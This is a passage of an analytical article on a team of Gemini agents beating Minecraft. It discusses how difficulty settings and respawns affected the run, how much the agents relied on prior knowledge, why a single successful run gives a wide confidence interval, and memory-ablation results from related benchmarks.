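Easy difficulty mainly reduces the damage monsters do. If an attack does d points of damage on Normal, it does 1.5d on Hard, and on Easy it does d/2 + 1 or d, whichever is smaller. A blow from the dragon's head does 10 points on Normal, 6 on Easy and 15 on Hard. A player has 20 points of health, so a player without armour or time to heal dies on the second blow on Normal and the fourth on Easy.

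The Easy setting matters less for dangers other than monsters. Falls, lava and drowning do the same damage on every setting. Hunger stops hurting players at half health on Easy and at one point of health on Normal, so it cannot kill by itself on either. But monsters caused most of the Gemini team's deaths, and the team would almost certainly have died more often on Normal. Bulicame ended the final fight with 2.5 points of health and might well have died on a harder setting.

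Nobody has repeated the Gemini run on Normal. Claude Opus 5's win shows that a language model can beat the game on that setting, although with more help from its tools. Difficulty can have a large effect in other games. *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Chen, 2026) reports that leading models win this card game more than 90 per cent of the time on its easiest setting and at most 20 per cent on its hardest. But a defeat in Slay the Spire ends the attempt, whereas a player who dies in ordinary Minecraft mainly loses time and possessions.

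For that reason, free respawns probably helped the Gemini team more than Easy difficulty did. Each player died about once every 10.8 minutes. If each had one life and deaths came at random at that rate, the last of the four would die after an average of 10.8 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4), or about 22 minutes. This understates survival in the early game, which is safer than the Nether or the End, and agents with one life might play more carefully. Even so, the team would have had almost no chance of lasting 27 hours.

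EviCraft ended an attempt when the agent died, so multiplying the full-access success rates for its separate stages in the table gives a rough estimate of the chance of opening the End portal without dying or running out of time. That chance is about 8 per cent. A stronger model than the mid-sized DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash might do better. But a full game would be harder, because EviCraft gave the agent fresh equipment at every stage and required only one blaze powder, and the estimate leaves out the dragon fight.

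Human players respawn too, so the Gemini team was playing by the normal rules.

### What the model already knew

Faldor and colleagues accept that the run tests whether an agent can use what the model learned about Minecraft and Mineflayer in training to write working programs and work with teammates, not whether it can play an unfamiliar game. That knowledge must have saved a lot of time. DreamerV3, which started with none, needed about 17 days of play to find a diamond, while the Gemini team had diamonds within two hours. Their interfaces also differed greatly, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference came from knowledge.

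The agents did not always use their prior knowledge. Minecraft guides routinely explain that the end crystals heal the dragon, so Argon had almost certainly learned this in training. The team entered the End 13 and a half hours into the run, but auratian did not point out that the crystals kept restoring the dragon's health until about 21 hours in. By then, the agents had spent more than seven hours on a fight they had little chance of winning.

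The interface may have contributed to the delay. Human players see a beam of light between the dragon and the crystal that is healing it, and a new player can guess what the beam means. The Gemini agents got only text, so they had to remember that crystals heal the dragon or work it out from the dragon's health. Mineflayer gave them much that human players lack, but it left out some things that human players can see.

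General knowledge of Minecraft also doesn't replace knowledge of the map. Su and colleagues asked new agents to find and mine iron, diamond or gold in a world that an earlier agent had explored. The new agents succeeded in 1 of 12 attempts without the earlier agent's memory and in 11 with all of it. Memory from before the earlier agent had found the ore helped no more than having none, so the benefit came from knowing where to go. The Gemini agents played on a random seed and had to find the places they needed for themselves.

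A better test of prior knowledge would use a game the model has hardly encountered. The SIMA Team did something like this by also testing SIMA 2 on ASKA, a Viking survival game that first went on sale in 2024 and is less likely to appear often in training data. Another option would be to change Minecraft's recipes and monsters so that some of what the model had learned was wrong. DeepMind tried neither with the Gemini team.

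Joseph Suarez, a reinforcement-learning researcher, had a different objection. He said that children kill the dragon in an afternoon and that NetHack is far harder. NetHack is a dungeon game from 1987 in which death is permanent, and many people play it for years without winning.

The point about children is fair if anyone takes the run as evidence that AI plays Minecraft as well as people do. A child who knows the game well may beat it in an afternoon, alone and using only what is on the screen, while four agents took 27 hours with much better information. But new players usually take far longer than an afternoon, and DeepMind does not claim that its agents play at a human level. It presents the run as a test of whether agents can write code and work together towards one goal for more than a day, and a child's speed has little bearing on that.

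A language model had already won NetHack, though Suarez may well be right that it is harder. *An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra won on 21 September, more than three weeks before DeepMind published its paper. It was Astra's third attempt and took 37,140 turns, using a harness Astra had written itself. Kenny, who has never won the game, values it as a test because a model can explain the right move and still fail to make it.

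Astra's NetHack win was in some ways more impressive. Astra could not come back after dying, and it played through a text terminal much like the one people use. But it could consult NetHack's source code, and because NetHack waits for each move, it could think for as long as it needed. The Gemini agents had to coordinate with one another and act while the game kept running.

### One win and no comparison runs

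DeepMind describes one attempt, which succeeded. The exact 95 per cent confidence interval for the team's true success rate therefore runs from 2.5 to 100 per cent. The interval allows a 2.5 per cent chance of error at each end, and the lower limit is 2.5 per cent because a team with that success rate would have a 2.5 per cent chance of winning a single attempt. The upper limit is 100 per cent because a team that always wins would have produced the same result.

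If a team won all of n attempts, the lower limit would be 0.025^(1/n). Five wins out of five would raise it to 48 per cent, and ten out of ten to 69 per cent. Ten runs as long as this one would cost about $5,200 at the introductory prices, which DeepMind can easily afford.

The interval uses only the final result, but the events of the run give some reason to expect a success rate well above 2.5 per cent. The team repeatedly recovered from setbacks, so its win did not depend on everything going right. Because players respawn and the dragon's crystals stay destroyed, most failures would have prolonged the run without ending it. But Astra's hours of potato farming in the Vals AI test suggest that an agent can stop making progress while still alive and playing. One run cannot show how often a Gemini team would get stuck like that.

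Repeating the same run would also not show why the team won. To find out, DeepMind would need to change one thing at a time, and it has not reported a run with a single agent, a different model or no shared memory. A single agent might have won more slowly, or might have lost its blaze powder so often that it never made the eyes of ender. A different model with the same tools might have done just as well.

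Su and colleagues came closest to making one of these comparisons by testing the same models with and without long-term memory. Without it, GPT-6 Astra completed 6.3 of the 24 milestones on the way to the dragon. It completed 11 and 12.7 with two earlier memory systems, and 16 with the researchers' own. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, improved only from 6 to 10.7, so the benefit also depended on the model.

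Astra's score fell from 16 to 9.7 when Su and colleagues removed the stored images from its memory, and to 9 when they stopped it from periodically turning its experience into general notes and procedures. Each figure is an average of only three runs, but the differences are large. The Gemini agents kept notes and reusable code throughout, so memory probably helped them a good deal too. However, Su and colleagues tested agents that played alone, so their results do not show how much the Gemini agents gained from sharing their notes.
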